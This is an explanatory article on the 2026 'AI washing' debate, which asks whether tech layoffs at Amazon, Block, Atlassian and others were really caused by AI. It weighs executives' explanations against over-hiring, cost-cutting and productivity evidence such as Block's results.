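# The "AI washing" debate: whether the tech layoffs of 2026 blamed on AI were caused by it

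## What the charge of AI washing means and how it arose

In the context of jobs, AI washing means attributing job cuts to artificial intelligence (AI) when other reasons explain them. The accusation became common in early 2026. Within a few months, Amazon, the payments company Block, the software maker Atlassian and several other technology companies announced thousands of job cuts, and many of their executives cited AI in explaining them. Critics replied that these companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, wanted lower costs or hoped to impress investors, and that AI sounded better than those reasons. Defenders of the companies largely accepted the explanation that new tools let fewer people do the same work. Another explanation is that AI led to the cuts without replacing anybody, because companies wanted the money for data centres and chips or expected the tools to take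 over the work later.

Some of the confusion comes from the term, which is older than the layoffs and used to mean something else.

### From greenwashing to layoffs

Whitewash is a cheap paint that hides what is under it. In 1986 the environmentalist Jay Westerveld adapted the word into "greenwashing" to describe companies that advertise a concern for nature but do not act on it. People have since coined many terms modeled on it.

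The term "AI washing" was in use by July 2017, when the technology research firm Gartner (2017) complained that vendors were applying the AI label "a little too indiscriminately" and compared the practice to greenwashing. Gartner counted more than 1,000 vendors that called themselves AI vendors or claimed to use AI in their products. Two years later Axios, in *The dangers of "AI washing"* (2019), reported a cruder case, in which the start-up Engineer.ai had raised nearly $30 million to automate app design while human developers overseas secretly made the apps. In such cases the falsehood is about whether a product uses AI at all, and regulators have since brought cases over claims of that kind.

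Applied to layoffs, the accusation is that the employer credits AI with more than it has done, much as Engineer.ai did, and keeps quiet about the other reasons for the cut.

Journalists were making this complaint before the label caught on. In July 2025, *Laying off workers because of AI is more of a fashionable excuse* (O'Brien, 2025) described half a year of layoff emails from technology companies, which often combined sympathy with a mention of AI. In January 2026, *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate*, the research firm Forrester's announcement of its forecast of AI's effect on American jobs, defined AI washing as "attributing financially motivated cuts to future AI implementation". Its grounds were that many of the companies had no tested AI system ready to fill the roles.

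The press took up the word within weeks. A New York Times article of 1 February, which ran in the Oman Observer as *Did AI take your job, or was your employer ‘AI-Washing’?* (2026), used it for companies that stress AI when "the picture may be more complex". Nine days later, *‘AI-washing’ and ‘forever layoffs’* (Zillman, 2026) applied it both to citing AI to justify layoffs that have other causes and to laying people off too early in the hope of savings from AI. Gartner has also adopted the new usage, and *A CCO’s Guide to Layoff Messaging in the Age of AI* advises chief communications officers not to use AI as a scapegoat.

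These definitions classify some layoffs differently. Suppose an executive sincerely expects AI to handle a team's work within a year and dismisses the team now. The decision may be reckless and the expectation may be wrong, but the executive has not hidden the reason. This is AI washing under Zillman's definition, but the narrower one requires that something other than AI explain the cut, so under that definition "anticipatory layoff" is the better name. The New York Times's wording is looser than both, since nearly every layoff is more complex than the press release suggests.

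The best-known endorsement of the charge came from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, he told the broadcaster CNBC-TV18 that there was "some AI washing", with people "blaming AI for layoffs that they would otherwise do", and also "some real displacement by AI of different kinds of jobs". He added that he did not know the exact percentage and that he expected the real effect on jobs to become "palpable" in the next few years (Rogelberg, 2026, *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud*). His remarks are weak evidence because he named no company and gave no figure, although headlines treated them as a confession. He also has conflicting interests, because OpenAI gains when customers believe that its products save labour and loses when the public blames those products for unemployment.

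### How the explanations changed

In 2022 and 2023 executives mostly blamed layoffs on the economy and their own hiring. *Mark Zuckerberg's Message to Meta Employees* (2022) announced in November that Meta would let go of more than 11,000 people, about 13% of its staff. Zuckerberg said he had expected the pandemic boom in online commerce to last and had invested accordingly. "I got this wrong," he wrote. Two months later *Update from CEO Andy Jassy on role eliminations* similarly attributed just over 18,000 cuts at Amazon to an "uncertain economy" and to having "hired rapidly over the last several years". Jassy did not mention AI, and Zuckerberg mentioned it only as one of the areas where Meta was concentrating its resources. He thought the company could keep its advantage in infrastructure "while spending less".

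By 2025 companies had begun to cite AI when explaining layoffs. George Kurtz of the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike cut 5% of its jobs and told staff that "AI flattens our hiring curve". Andrew Anagnost of the design-software company Autodesk cut 1,350 jobs, about 9%, partly to "accelerate investments" in AI. O'Brien quoted both, along with similar language from the business-software company Workday and India's Tata Consultancy Services. By the autumn companies outside technology were citing AI too. *Companies Are Warming Up to Saying AI is the Reason* (Ghosh, 2025) reported that the airline Lufthansa had listed "the increased use of artificial intelligence" among its reasons for cutting 4,000 administrative positions by the end of the decade.

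Block changed its explanation for its layoffs within a year. In March 2025 its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, emailed staff about laying off 8% of them. *Block Cuts 8% of Staff Citing ‘Strategy’ and ‘Performance’ Issues* (PYMNTS) quoted him as saying that the aim was not "replacing folks with AI"; he wanted better performance and a flatter organisation. Eleven months later he cut more than 4,000 of Block's just over 10,000 jobs. "Intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company," he wrote in a letter to shareholders quoted by Fortune (2026).

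Amazon, by contrast, retreated from linking its cuts to AI. In June 2025 Jassy told employees that he expected AI to "reduce our total corporate workforce" over the next few years (Fortune, 2025). After the company cut 14,000 corporate jobs in October, however, he said the cuts were "not really AI-driven, not right now at least" (Rumage, 2026, *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it ‘AI Washing’?*). He pointed to culture and to the layers of management that had built up during years of rapid growth. When 16,000 more cuts followed in January 2026, Beth Galetti, Amazon's head of human resources, wrote in a memo that the reasons were "reducing layers, increasing ownership, and removing bureaucracy", and did not include AI.

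The comparison with 2022 is weak evidence that companies now cite AI as a pretext. Zuckerberg wrote his memo three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so he could hardly have credited such tools with doing anyone's job. Block's reversal is more suggestive because it took only eleven months, but AI tools for writing software improved a good deal in that time, and Dorsey's claim was that something had changed. Amazon is also a problem for the critics, because Jassy stopped citing AI even though he had every reason to continue if it is such an attractive excuse.

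### The main cuts from October 2025

The announcements at the centre of the dispute ran from the autumn of 2025 into the spring of 2026. The reasons below are the ones the companies gave.

- October 2025: Amazon, about 14,000 corporate jobs, which Fortune (2025) put at about 4% of its corporate staff. Reason: less bureaucracy, fewer layers, and a shift of resources to its "biggest bets".
- October 2025: Chegg, an online education company, 45% of its staff. Reason: the "new realities of AI", which had reduced its traffic and revenue, according to The Daily Upside's *With AI Washing, C-Suite Lets Tech Take the Credit (and the Blame)*.
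- November 2025: HP, the computer maker, as many as 6,000 jobs by 2028. Reason: an opportunity to "embed AI into HP".
- January 2026: Autodesk, 1,000 jobs, mostly in sales. Reason: redirecting investment towards AI, according to The Irish Times' *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts* (2026).
- January 2026: Pinterest, the image-sharing site, about 15% of its staff. Reason, in part: "reallocating resources to AI-focused roles", as the Oman Observer article quotes it.
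- January 2026: Amazon again, about 16,000 jobs. DW put the total since October at around 30,000 corporate jobs, which is between 8% and 9% of the 350,000 or so corporate employees Amazon had before the cuts. Reason: layers, ownership and bureaucracy.
- February 2026: Block, more than 4,000 jobs, about 40% of its staff. Reason: AI tools, together with smaller and flatter teams.
- March 2026: Atlassian, 1,600 jobs. Reason: to "self-fund further investment in AI", in the words that The Irish Times quoted.
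- April 2026: Snap, the company behind Snapchat, about 1,000 jobs, or 16% of its staff. Rogelberg reported that its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, cited AI.

### The test, and three ways for AI to be the cause

A usable test, drawn from Altman's phrase about layoffs that companies "would otherwise do," is whether the company would have cut the job at that time without AI. If it would have, AI did not cause the loss, whatever the company announced.

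The words "at this time" matter because an overstaffed company might have cut a job eventually, and AI might only have brought the date forward. Dorsey described his own choice as one of timing, writing in a post that he could "cut gradually over months or years as this shift plays out" or act at once (quoted in Axios, *Dorsey's radical workforce reset may embolden CEOs*, 2026). The words "this job" matter because when a company has to save a fixed sum, AI may determine which teams lose people even though it had nothing to do with the need to save.

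AI can enter a decision to lay off workers in three ways. The most familiar is displacement, where an AI system already does the work or lets fewer people do it. Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, said in September 2025 that he had laid off 4,000 workers because AI meant he needed "less heads". In an anticipatory layoff, the company cuts jobs because it expects AI to do the work later. Jassy's message of June 2025 was entirely in the future tense, and so is much of what executives have said about AI and headcount. Peter Cappelli, a professor at the Wharton School, gave a reason to doubt such predictions when he told the New York Times that "it hasn't happened yet."

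On the remaining route, a company cuts jobs because it needs the money to invest in AI, whether or not AI can do the work. WorldatWork, an association for people who manage pay and benefits, has explained that staff are the largest cost at many companies, so leaders who want to invest in AI look for savings there. Atlassian was unusually frank about this reasoning when it used the term "self-fund".

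Much of the public argument fails to distinguish between these routes. Showing that no AI system could do the work of the people who left rules out displacement, but it does not rule out AI as a cause. AI still causes the job losses if a company dismisses a capable team, does not replace it, and spends the salaries on chips. Likewise, an executive who truthfully calls a cut part of a move to AI has not shown that the tools work.

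Chegg fits none of the three routes. By its own account, it lost traffic and revenue to AI, and it cut staff because the business shrank. The cut still passes the test, since without AI the revenue would presumably have held up better. But it is evidence of competition from AI products, and offers very little evidence on whether an employer can use AI to run the same business with fewer people.

Most of the listed cuts are harder to place, because a company can have several reasons at once. In Amazon's October 2025 memo, for example, Galetti cited bureaucracy, layers of management and the need for resources for the company's largest projects. She also explained that a healthy company still had to cut because AI, "the most transformative technology we've seen since the Internet", let companies innovate much faster, and Amazon had to be leaner to keep up. She did not claim that AI was doing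 anybody's job. According to the New York Times article, most analysts thought that Amazon was freeing money for AI investments such as data centres. Block's reasons were similarly mixed. Axios noted that its shares had lost 76% of their value in five years, which put Dorsey under pressure to act, though he denied that the layoffs had to do with financial performance.

The reasons can also differ among people laid off in the same announcement. Suppose a company cuts 1,000 jobs. It would have cut 600 anyway because it had hired too many people, AI tools have taken over the work of 250, and it cuts the other 150 to pay for AI computing. AI then explains 400 of the cuts, so anyone who blames it for all 1,000, or calls it a pretext for all of them, is wrong. The public sees only the total and the company's explanation. Even the company may not know how the total divides, because managers who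 are given a savings target don't have to record why they chose each person.

The test gives an odd result when either of two reasons would have been enough on its own. If a company was going to close a team to save money, and an AI system had also made the team unnecessary, the jobs would have been lost even without AI, so by the test AI did not cause the loss. Yet an executive who names AI has given a true reason and left out another. Whether that counts as AI washing depends on how much an employer owes the public beyond not lying.

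## The case that AI let companies do the same work with fewer people

According to the companies and their defenders, AI coding tools improved so much in late 2025 and early 2026 that a few people could finish in days what had taken a larger team weeks. A company that kept all its staff would be paying for labour it no longer needed while its competitors saved that money. Defenders add that small companies hold fewer meetings and wait for fewer approvals, so a company should also get faster as it shrinks. Mark Zuckerberg made a version of this argument in January 2026, when he said that "a single very talented person" could now finish projects that used to need big teams (Roytburg, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg is poised to finish what Jack Dorsey started*).

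Block is the best test of the argument, because Dorsey tied a very large cut directly to AI tools and the company has since published three quarters of results.

### Dorsey's letter and the tools he credited

On 26 February 2026 Dorsey told shareholders that Block, which owns the Cash App payment service and the Square payment system for shops, would cut its staff from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000. In Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* he presented the cuts as a choice the company was making while it was doing well. Gross profit (revenue minus the direct costs of earning it) had grown 17% in 2025, to $10.36 billion, and 24% in the last quarter.

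Dorsey argued that a much smaller team using Block's own AI tools "can do more and do it better", and that the tools were improving every week. He thought most companies were late to notice, and predicted that the majority would reach the same conclusion and make similar changes within a year. He wanted to "get there honestly and on our own terms".

Dorsey gave almost no evidence for this in the letter. Amrita Ahuja, then Block's chief operating and financial officer, supplied some in the prepared remarks that Block published for its earnings call. She said that small teams with AI coding tools had finished engineering work in a fraction of the weeks it would once have taken, and that the amount of production code (code that customers use) per engineer had risen more than 40% since September. She was also more careful than Dorsey, saying that some of Block's automation was nearly complete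 but other parts were "earlier in their maturity", and that the long-term effect would depend on "thoughtful implementation at scale". So even by its own account, Block seems to have made at least some of the cuts in anticipation of automation it had not finished.

Block's AI tools are real and fairly well described. In early 2024, the company began developing goose, an agentic harness (software that lets an AI model carry out tasks on a company's systems instead of only answering questions). A later tool, Builderbot, checks proposed code changes against a wider view of Block's software and writes changes of its own. In the May shareholder letter attached to Block's *Form 8-K* (2026), Dorsey reported that Builderbot was making 15% of production code changes almost alone, with a person only deciding whether to release them, and that code changes per engineer had reached more than 2.5 times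 the January level by mid-April.

Dorsey reported that the rate of incidents after a code change was over 70% lower in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, which suggests that producing code faster did not make it break more often. However, he credited a wider effort on reliability as well as AI, and most of that quarter came before the layoffs.

The figure for code changes per engineer is harder to interpret. An engineer can split the same work into more changes, and the figure compares output before and after the layoffs, so it depends partly on who left. Suppose 100 engineers make 1,000 changes a month, and the 40 who leave had made only 100 of those. The average then rises from 10 changes per engineer to 15, a 50% increase, even though nobody is working faster.

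Dorsey's explanation of the decision has changed since February. He told Wired soon afterwards that sharp recent advances in AI tools had prompted the cuts. Several former employees disputed this in The Guardian, and one distinguished what was technically possible from what chief executives believed about AI, according to LeadDev's *The latest tech layoffs have all the hallmarks of AI washing* (2026). In August Dorsey was recommending the same reorganisation to other businesses (Adams, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*, 2026). By December he was stressing management, and explained the 4,000 dismissals by a chain of command that slowed down information and by a model with fewer bosses, according to Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026).

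The later account is consistent with the letter, in which Dorsey had described an AI model that would "fully orchestrate the company's operations". If software can keep everyone informed of what others are doing, a company needs fewer managers to pass the information along. In May he pointed out that Block's staff work remotely and leave a written record of their decisions, which AI can read. But a company can remove layers of management without AI. Dorsey had given a flatter organisation as a reason for the much smaller cut of March 2025, when he denied that AI was replacing people.

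His forecast about other companies runs until the end of February 2027. Many technology companies have made cuts since he wrote it, but they are far from a majority of companies. Even if the forecast came true, it would be weak evidence for his thesis, because companies copy each other. In a note that Roytburg quotes, Mark Shmulik, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, warned of "a cascade of hurried pivots" by companies imitating Meta if its reorganisation seemed to work.

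### Block since the cut

The company's gross profit grew 27% year over year in the first quarter of 2026, 25% in the second and 22% in the third. Growth had been 24% just before the layoffs, so losing about 40% of the staff has not visibly slowed it or sped it up.

Profits rose much more. Shaju and Srivastava (2026), in *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*, reported third-quarter adjusted operating income, which leaves out restructuring charges and some other costs, of $923 million, up from $480 million a year earlier. Block expects the February restructuring to save $800 million to $900 million a year. That is $200 million to $225 million a quarter, about half of the $443 million increase. Losses on loans and other customer debts also rose by about $240 million over the year, which offset a good part of what the extra lending earned. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block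 (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) therefore seems to overstate the role of Cash App's lending business in attributing the rise almost entirely to it.

Block's results look weaker under standard accounting rules. It made an operating loss of $172 million in the first quarter. In the second quarter, its operating income was $447 million, down from $484 million a year earlier, according to VectorShift.

Profit would probably rise in the first year after a company stopped paying 4,000 people, whether or not AI did their work. The pace of new products is more relevant. When an analyst asked for a progress report in August, Dorsey said that Block was "definitely on track" and that the biggest proof was how fast it shipped products. His example in AllMind's *Q2 2026 Block Inc Earnings Call* was Buzz, a platform on which people and AI agents work together, which a very small team had built. Block also shipped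 130 new Square features in the first half of the year. This is decent evidence that the company can still build products, though it would be stronger with a count from the first half of 2025 for comparison.

Block cut about 40% of its staff, but its product development spending fell only 11% from a year earlier, to $636 million in the third quarter. *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), a Taiwanese report from 商傳媒 that gives the spending figure, takes it as a sign of AI filling the gap. Spending may have fallen less than headcount because Block spared its engineers, or because the cost of AI tools offset some of the savings. The same report describes Builderlab, a service through which Block now sells its internal AI tools to other companies. Block expects its first direct revenue from AI tools in the last quarter of 2026, so Dorsey now has a commercial reason to promote them in addition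 to defending the layoffs.

Since the announcement, Block has enlarged its field sales team in the United States and abroad, in the first quarter, and at least four of the people it dismissed told reporters within weeks that it had rehired them. Four rehires out of 4,000 dismissals are too few to show that the cut was a mistake.

Dorsey had argued in February for one large reduction because repeated rounds are "destructive to morale, to focus, and to the trust" of customers and shareholders, but Block cut jobs again later that year. On 4 November it told employees in customer operations, risk operations and a department for learning and content that it was eliminating their roles, according to Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, which relays reporting by Business Insider. Block did not disclose how many jobs it cut. The internal notice referred to "using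 better tools to handle routine tasks" and did not mention AI. It is still a more specific claim of displacement than anything in the February letter, because it connects particular departments with a particular kind of work.

### Salesforce's support staff

Customer support is easier to measure than engineering because a company can count the conversations. Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff said on a podcast in 2025 that the company's support staff had fallen from 9,000 to about 5,000, and that AI agents were handling about half of its customer conversations. The agents answer routine questions and pass the ones they cannot resolve to a person. Salesforce sells this technology to other companies as Agentforce, so Benioff had a commercial interest in saying that it works.

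Handing half of the conversations to AI might not explain the whole reduction of 4,000 jobs, even though that is 44% of the original 9,000, because the conversations AI can finish are presumably the easier ones. If the easier half took up only a third of the staff's hours, handing it to AI would free about 3,000 people, and the other 1,000 jobs would need a different explanation.

Salesforce said afterwards that it had fewer support cases to handle, no longer needed to replace support engineers who left, and had moved hundreds of employees into other work such as sales. Some of the 4,000 jobs therefore disappeared without a layoff, which is still displacement if AI now does the work.

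### What changed in software work

Two software projects from 2026 each relied mainly on one engineer working with AI. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from one programming language to another. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the port took 11 days with one engineer supervising Anthropic's model Claude. GitHub, which hosts software projects, rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot coding agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work with support from a team, and the AI cost about $120,000. The engineer estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex newsletter, November 2026).

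These cases show that one person with AI can now finish some very large jobs that used to need a team. They are evidence against the claim that AI coding tools only autocomplete a few lines.

They show less about a whole company, partly because a rewrite suits AI unusually well. The old program specifies what the new one has to do, and engineers can check the result automatically by running both. Most of a payment company's work has no such specification or automatic check. Somebody has to decide which product to build, settle terms with a bank or work out why a customer's money is missing. Dorsey conceded part of this on the August call, when he said AI makes software easier to build and "what's harder is knowing what to build".

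The rewrites also may not have replaced anybody. Without AI, a company might never have started a rewrite that would take a team two years. In that case AI let the company do more work, which is good for the company but gives it no reason to dismiss people.

Faster coding can create work elsewhere. Vinny Costa, a software engineer who worked at a large gaming company until the end of 2025, told LeadDev that coding tools had left product managers, business analysts and middle managers with more decisions to make and more meetings to hold. Michael O'Grady of Forrester, who compared workers' skills with what recent AI models can do, told the same publication that AI would augment most of the jobs it affects, and that computing and mathematical jobs were only a small share of those at risk. Costa was describing only his own experience, and O'Grady's estimate will quickly become outdated as the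 models improve, but both are reasons not to judge a whole company's productivity by its fastest engineers.

### The arithmetic of a 40% cut

If a company cuts a share *c* of its staff, each remaining worker has to produce 1/(1 − *c*) times as much to keep output the same. For a 40% cut, that is about 1.67 times as much, or 67% more. Ahuja's figure of 40% more code per engineer is well below that. If everyone at Block had improved by that much, 60% of the staff would have produced 0.6 × 1.4 = 84% of the old output. The April figure of 2.5 times as many code changes would be more than enough, but it covers only engineers and has the problems described above.

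The target is harder to reach when AI speeds up only some of a worker's tasks. If AI makes a worker *k* times as fast on tasks that fill a share *s* of working hours, it saves *s* × (1 − 1/*k*) of those hours. For example, doubling the speed of tasks that fill 30% of the week saves 15% of the week. The table gives the savings for other cases.

| Share of hours that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Five times as fast | Ten times as fast |
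|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 24% | 27% |
| 50% | 25% | 40% | 45% |
| 80% | 40% | 64% | 72% |

However fast AI gets, it can't save 40% of a company's hours unless it helps with at least 40% of them. If coding filled 30% of the hours, a tool that finished all of it instantly would save only 30%. This is the main reason to doubt that coding tools alone could justify Block's cut. The calculation also leaves out the time people spend checking what the tools produce, which would reduce the savings.

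Defenders can reply that any company that reorganises also drops some work and reduces coordination. Dorsey promised "extreme focus" on four areas in his letter, which implies doing less of everything else. Coordination shrinks faster than headcount, because a team of ten has 45 pairs of people who might need to talk and a team of six has 15.

This reply is somewhat persuasive. Suppose a company cuts its staff from 10,000 to 6,000 and drops 15% of its work. Suppose the remaining staff also spend 15% of their time on coordination instead of 25%, which leaves 85% of the week for productive work, up from 75%. AI then has to raise their output per productive hour by only 25%, rather than the 67% needed without those changes. These figures are invented, but none is far-fetched.

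The reply also reduces the share of the job cuts that AI explains. With a 25% gain in productivity and no other change, the company could do its old work with 8,000 people, so AI would account for 2,000 of the 4,000 lost jobs. The rest would depend on dropping projects and flattening the organisation, which managers could have done years earlier. Defenders can argue that the tools made the flatter organisation workable, which may be partly true at Block, but they would need evidence about managers' work rather than figures about code.

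### Did Block simply have too many people?

Critics argue that Block was just undoing earlier growth in its headcount, which roughly tripled between 2019 and 2022. In late 2023, when Block had 13,000 employees, Dorsey himself wrote that the company's growth had "far outpaced the growth of our business and revenue". Some of the new staff came with acquisitions, such as the instalment-payment company Afterpay in 2022, but Block did not necessarily need all of them.

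The critics are right that Block was cutting staff before Dorsey credited AI with anything. It dismissed about 1,000 people in January 2024 and 931 in March 2025. Morningstar's *Block Inc*, a company profile from around that time, gives a headcount of 11,372. Before the February 2026 cut, the headcount was just over 10,000, nearly 3,000 below its peak. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) describes the February cut as part of a restructuring that began in 2024 while the share price lagged.

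The full February cut is harder to explain by over-hiring. The business kept growing while the staff shrank, and Block's gross profit per employee rose from about $780,000 in 2024 to about $1 million in 2025. If all 4,000 people were left over from the hiring boom, Block needed fewer than 6,000 employees in early 2026. It would have needed no more than that in late 2023, when the business was smaller, so over half of its 13,000 employees would have been surplus. That is possible, but it would mean that Dorsey, who had already admitted the problem, kept thousands of unnecessary people through two rounds of layoffs.

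An earlier news report gives a rough idea of what Block would have cut anyway. On 7 February, less than three weeks before the letter, *Dorsey's Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026) reported a reduction of at most about 1,000 jobs. If that was the ordinary cost-cutting plan, it amounts to a quarter of the later total. But Dorsey may already have been preparing the larger cut, so a quarter is better treated as a low estimate of the share that over-hiring and cost explain.

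Block's results don't show how much higher the true share is. A company would have kept growing after such layoffs if it had thousands of surplus employees or if its tools had made the remaining staff far more productive. A breakdown of the 4,000 jobs by team would help more than another good quarter, because faster coding doesn't explain well why a company would cut teams that write no code.

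## The case that AI is a cover for over-hiring and cost-cutting

Some of the people Block dismissed were probably surplus before its AI tools arrived. Sceptics think the same is true of most layoffs that employers attribute to AI. They argue that the companies had ordinary reasons to cut jobs and that many had no AI system that could do the work. AI was also a more flattering explanation, they say, so executives had a motive to give it whether or not it was true.

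The first step proves little without the second, because almost every company has an ordinary reason to cut jobs. The second is evidence against displacement by AI, but only the third explains why executives would mention AI at all.

### The ordinary reasons

Sceptics usually start with over-hiring. Manish Jain of the advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group told Rumage that many organisations "went overboard on hiring" during and after the pandemic, and that there was never enough demand to justify it. Technology companies have cut more than 700,000 jobs worldwide since 2022, according to a count by the tracking site Layoffs.fyi cited in the Oman Observer article. Much of that was a correction for over-hiring. Executives seldom cited AI before 2025, so the industry was able to cut jobs on a large scale without it.

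Martha Gimbel, who runs the Yale Budget Lab, an economic policy research centre, gives more weight to the wider economy. In an interview for *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it* (Rogelberg, 2026), she listed falling immigration, tariffs, uncertainty about government policy, and the after-effects of pandemic hiring and of the Federal Reserve's interest rate rises. Her group's data had shown no large effect of AI on the labour market as a whole.

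Healthy companies can have such reasons too. Chris Martin, a researcher at the employer-review site Glassdoor, told Zillman that some were simply choosing to raise profits by cutting staff. He called this a "hangover effect" from the years when employers competed hard for workers. If he is right, Block's layoffs could have been ordinary cost-cutting even though, as Dorsey pointed out, the company was growing at the time.

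This evidence shows that the companies could have had other reasons for the layoffs, which few of their defenders would deny. S&P Global (2026) concluded more modestly that AI alone could not explain recent workforce reductions and that other factors were often at least as important.

### Whether the companies had AI that could do the work

In January 2026 Forrester argued that employers who attributed layoffs to AI often had no "mature, vetted" AI software to take over the work. The claim rests partly on conversations with clients, which J. P. Gownder, a principal analyst at the firm, described in a blog post quoted in TechFinitive's *Is AI coming for your job?*. Clients would say they were laying off a fifth of their staff because of AI and ask for advice. When the analysts asked whether an application was ready to take over the jobs, "nine out of ten times the answer is no", and the clients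 had not started on one. Gownder concluded that most of these layoffs were made for financial reasons and that AI was the scapegoat, "at least today".

He has also given a different account. In The Week's *Companies are increasingly AI washing*, he describes chief executives who know little about AI and decide to lay off 20% to 30% of their employees because they believe AI will fill the gap. Unlike executives who knowingly use AI as a scapegoat, these executives believe what they say, so their layoffs are anticipatory. The nine-in-ten figure doesn't show how many clients belong to each group.

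That figure also comes from Forrester's clients, who are an unusual sample. Forrester sells advice on managing this transition, and companies with a working AI system need that advice less, so unprepared companies are probably overrepresented. The clients also come from many industries, whereas the disputed layoffs are mostly at technology companies.

Gownder's question also suits some jobs better than others. A support chatbot can take over a role, and a company can say whether it has one that works. A coding assistant doesn't take over anyone's role, but a team of ten engineers who all use one may need only seven. The company would then have to answer no to Gownder's question, even though AI had reduced the number of people it needed. Gownder conceded something like this to The Daily Upside, saying that software development was less open to AI washing because AI can produce good code quickly.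 The concession is a large one because so many of the companies in dispute make software, although they also cut people who don't write it. Most of the jobs Autodesk cut in January, for example, were in sales.

Two surveys cited by Rumage are consistent with Forrester's view. When the job site Resume.org surveyed hiring managers in the United States, only 9% said that AI had fully replaced certain roles, while 45% said that it had partly reduced the need for new hires. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, only 2% had made large staff reductions because of AI they had actually put into use. These results suggest that wholesale replacement was rare in early 2026, though they would not capture some of the smaller savings from giving good tools to the remaining employees.

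AI tools have improved since then, so the second step could have been right in January and wrong by the autumn. Carl-Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at the Oxford Internet Institute, was still sceptical in August. He said in The Irish Times that he had seen no "compelling evidence" that these firms were automating much work, and that many of the announcements were meant to impress investors. However, companies publish so little about which tasks their software has taken over that outsiders would struggle to find such evidence even if it existed.

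### Why AI makes a better announcement

Molly Kinder, a senior research fellow at the Brookings Institution, told the New York Times, in the article that ran in the Oman Observer, that an anticipatory layoff lets an executive signal "I'm cutting-edge, I've adopted AI, and I've figured out savings". Investors welcome that message much more than an admission that the business is ailing. The executive need not be lying for her argument to hold, because a company could expect real savings and still choose to talk about them because investors like to hear it.

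Gimbel argued that executives talk about a fast-changing world and investing to win the future because they want to avoid blame. No chief executive, she told Rogelberg, would announce that he had "totally mismanaged the macroeconomic situation" and ask shareholders to go on trusting him. In a report that Rogelberg quotes, the economic research firm Oxford Economics also suspected that some firms wanted to "dress up layoffs as a good news story" when the bad news was past over-hiring.

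Gimbel also thinks that companies fear the government. She told the Guardian, in remarks quoted by The Week, that parts of corporate America are reluctant to say anything negative about the economic effects of the Trump administration "because they feel that there will be consequences". An employer that blames tariffs rather than AI for its layoffs risks a public attack from the president. Peter Cohan, who teaches management at Babson College, told Rumage that blaming tariffs invites political trouble and blaming weak sales may lead investors to sell, which leaves AI as "the least bad reason companies can use".

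The fear of retaliation should be strongest at companies that import goods, because tariffs raise their costs directly. Atlassian and Autodesk sell software, so they have much less to say about tariffs. Amazon sells many imported products, so it has one of the clearest interests in tariffs among the large technology companies, but it did not blame AI for its biggest cuts.

Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, makes a milder charge in the University of Sydney commentary *Tech companies are blaming massive layoffs on AI* (March 2026). He accepts that the automation story is "partly true", and names computer programmers, customer service representatives and data entry workers as the most exposed. But he writes that restructuring, over-hiring and investors' demands for better margins coincided with real advances in AI, and that company statements rarely acknowledge them together.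 He adds that AI-related shares had produced about 75% of the returns of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, since the launch of ChatGPT. Presenting a layoff as part of a move to AI therefore sends investors a signal that plain cost-cutting does not.

Gal's version is the easiest to defend because it doesn't require anyone to have lied. It is also harder to use against a particular company, since almost every layoff announcement leaves something out. His opening examples of companies that attributed layoffs to greater reliance on AI include Amazon, which did not explain its layoffs that way.

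The Resume.org survey offers some direct evidence that managers choose the explanation for its effect. Nearly 60% of the hiring managers surveyed said they emphasised AI when explaining cuts or reduced hiring because people view it more favourably than financial constraints. Still, a manager can emphasise a reason without inventing it, and hiring managers do not usually write to shareholders.

### Amazon's changing explanations

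Amazon cut more corporate jobs than any other company in the first months of the dispute, and its explanations changed several times. On 17 June 2025, Andy Jassy told employees by email that he expected AI to shrink the corporate workforce. He wrote that some existing jobs would need fewer people and other kinds of work would need more, according to Fortune. He soon repeated the forecast to the CNBC presenter Jim Cramer, adding that AI was relieving employees of rote work and making their jobs "more interesting" (Fortune, 2025).

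The first large cut, of about 14,000 jobs, came on 28 October. In a memo published by Amazon, Beth Galetti presented it as continuing a programme Jassy had begun the year before to strengthen the company's culture and remove layers of management. She also warned that Amazon expected to find more such savings in 2026.

Two days later, Jassy told investors that the reason for the layoffs was culture, not AI or money. *CEO Andy Jassy says Amazon's 14,000 layoffs weren't about cutting costs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quotes him as calling the decision "not really financially driven". He acknowledged that rapid growth leaves a company with "a lot more people than what you had before" (Fortune, 2025). He argued that the extra layers of management can weaken the authority of the employees who do the actual work and should be making quick decisions.

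The cut of about 16,000 jobs followed in late January 2026. Galetti wrote in the memo (Amazon, 2026) that many teams had finished reorganising in October and others had only just done so, which suggests that the two rounds were one programme of about 30,000 jobs. Amazon had revealed the plan early by mistakenly sending some of its cloud-computing staff an email that seemed to call it "Project Dawn", DW reported. Galetti told employees that Amazon did not plan to announce broad reductions every few months. Around the same time, Jassy said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that he could see Amazon operating with fewer employees in the coming years because of AI (Quartz, 2026).

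The company has made smaller cuts since:

- In July 2026 Amazon eliminated an undisclosed number of jobs in its division for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could learn and apply knowledge as a person does. A spokesperson told Millward (2026), in *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report*, that it was "sharpening our focus" on the projects that mattered most to customers.
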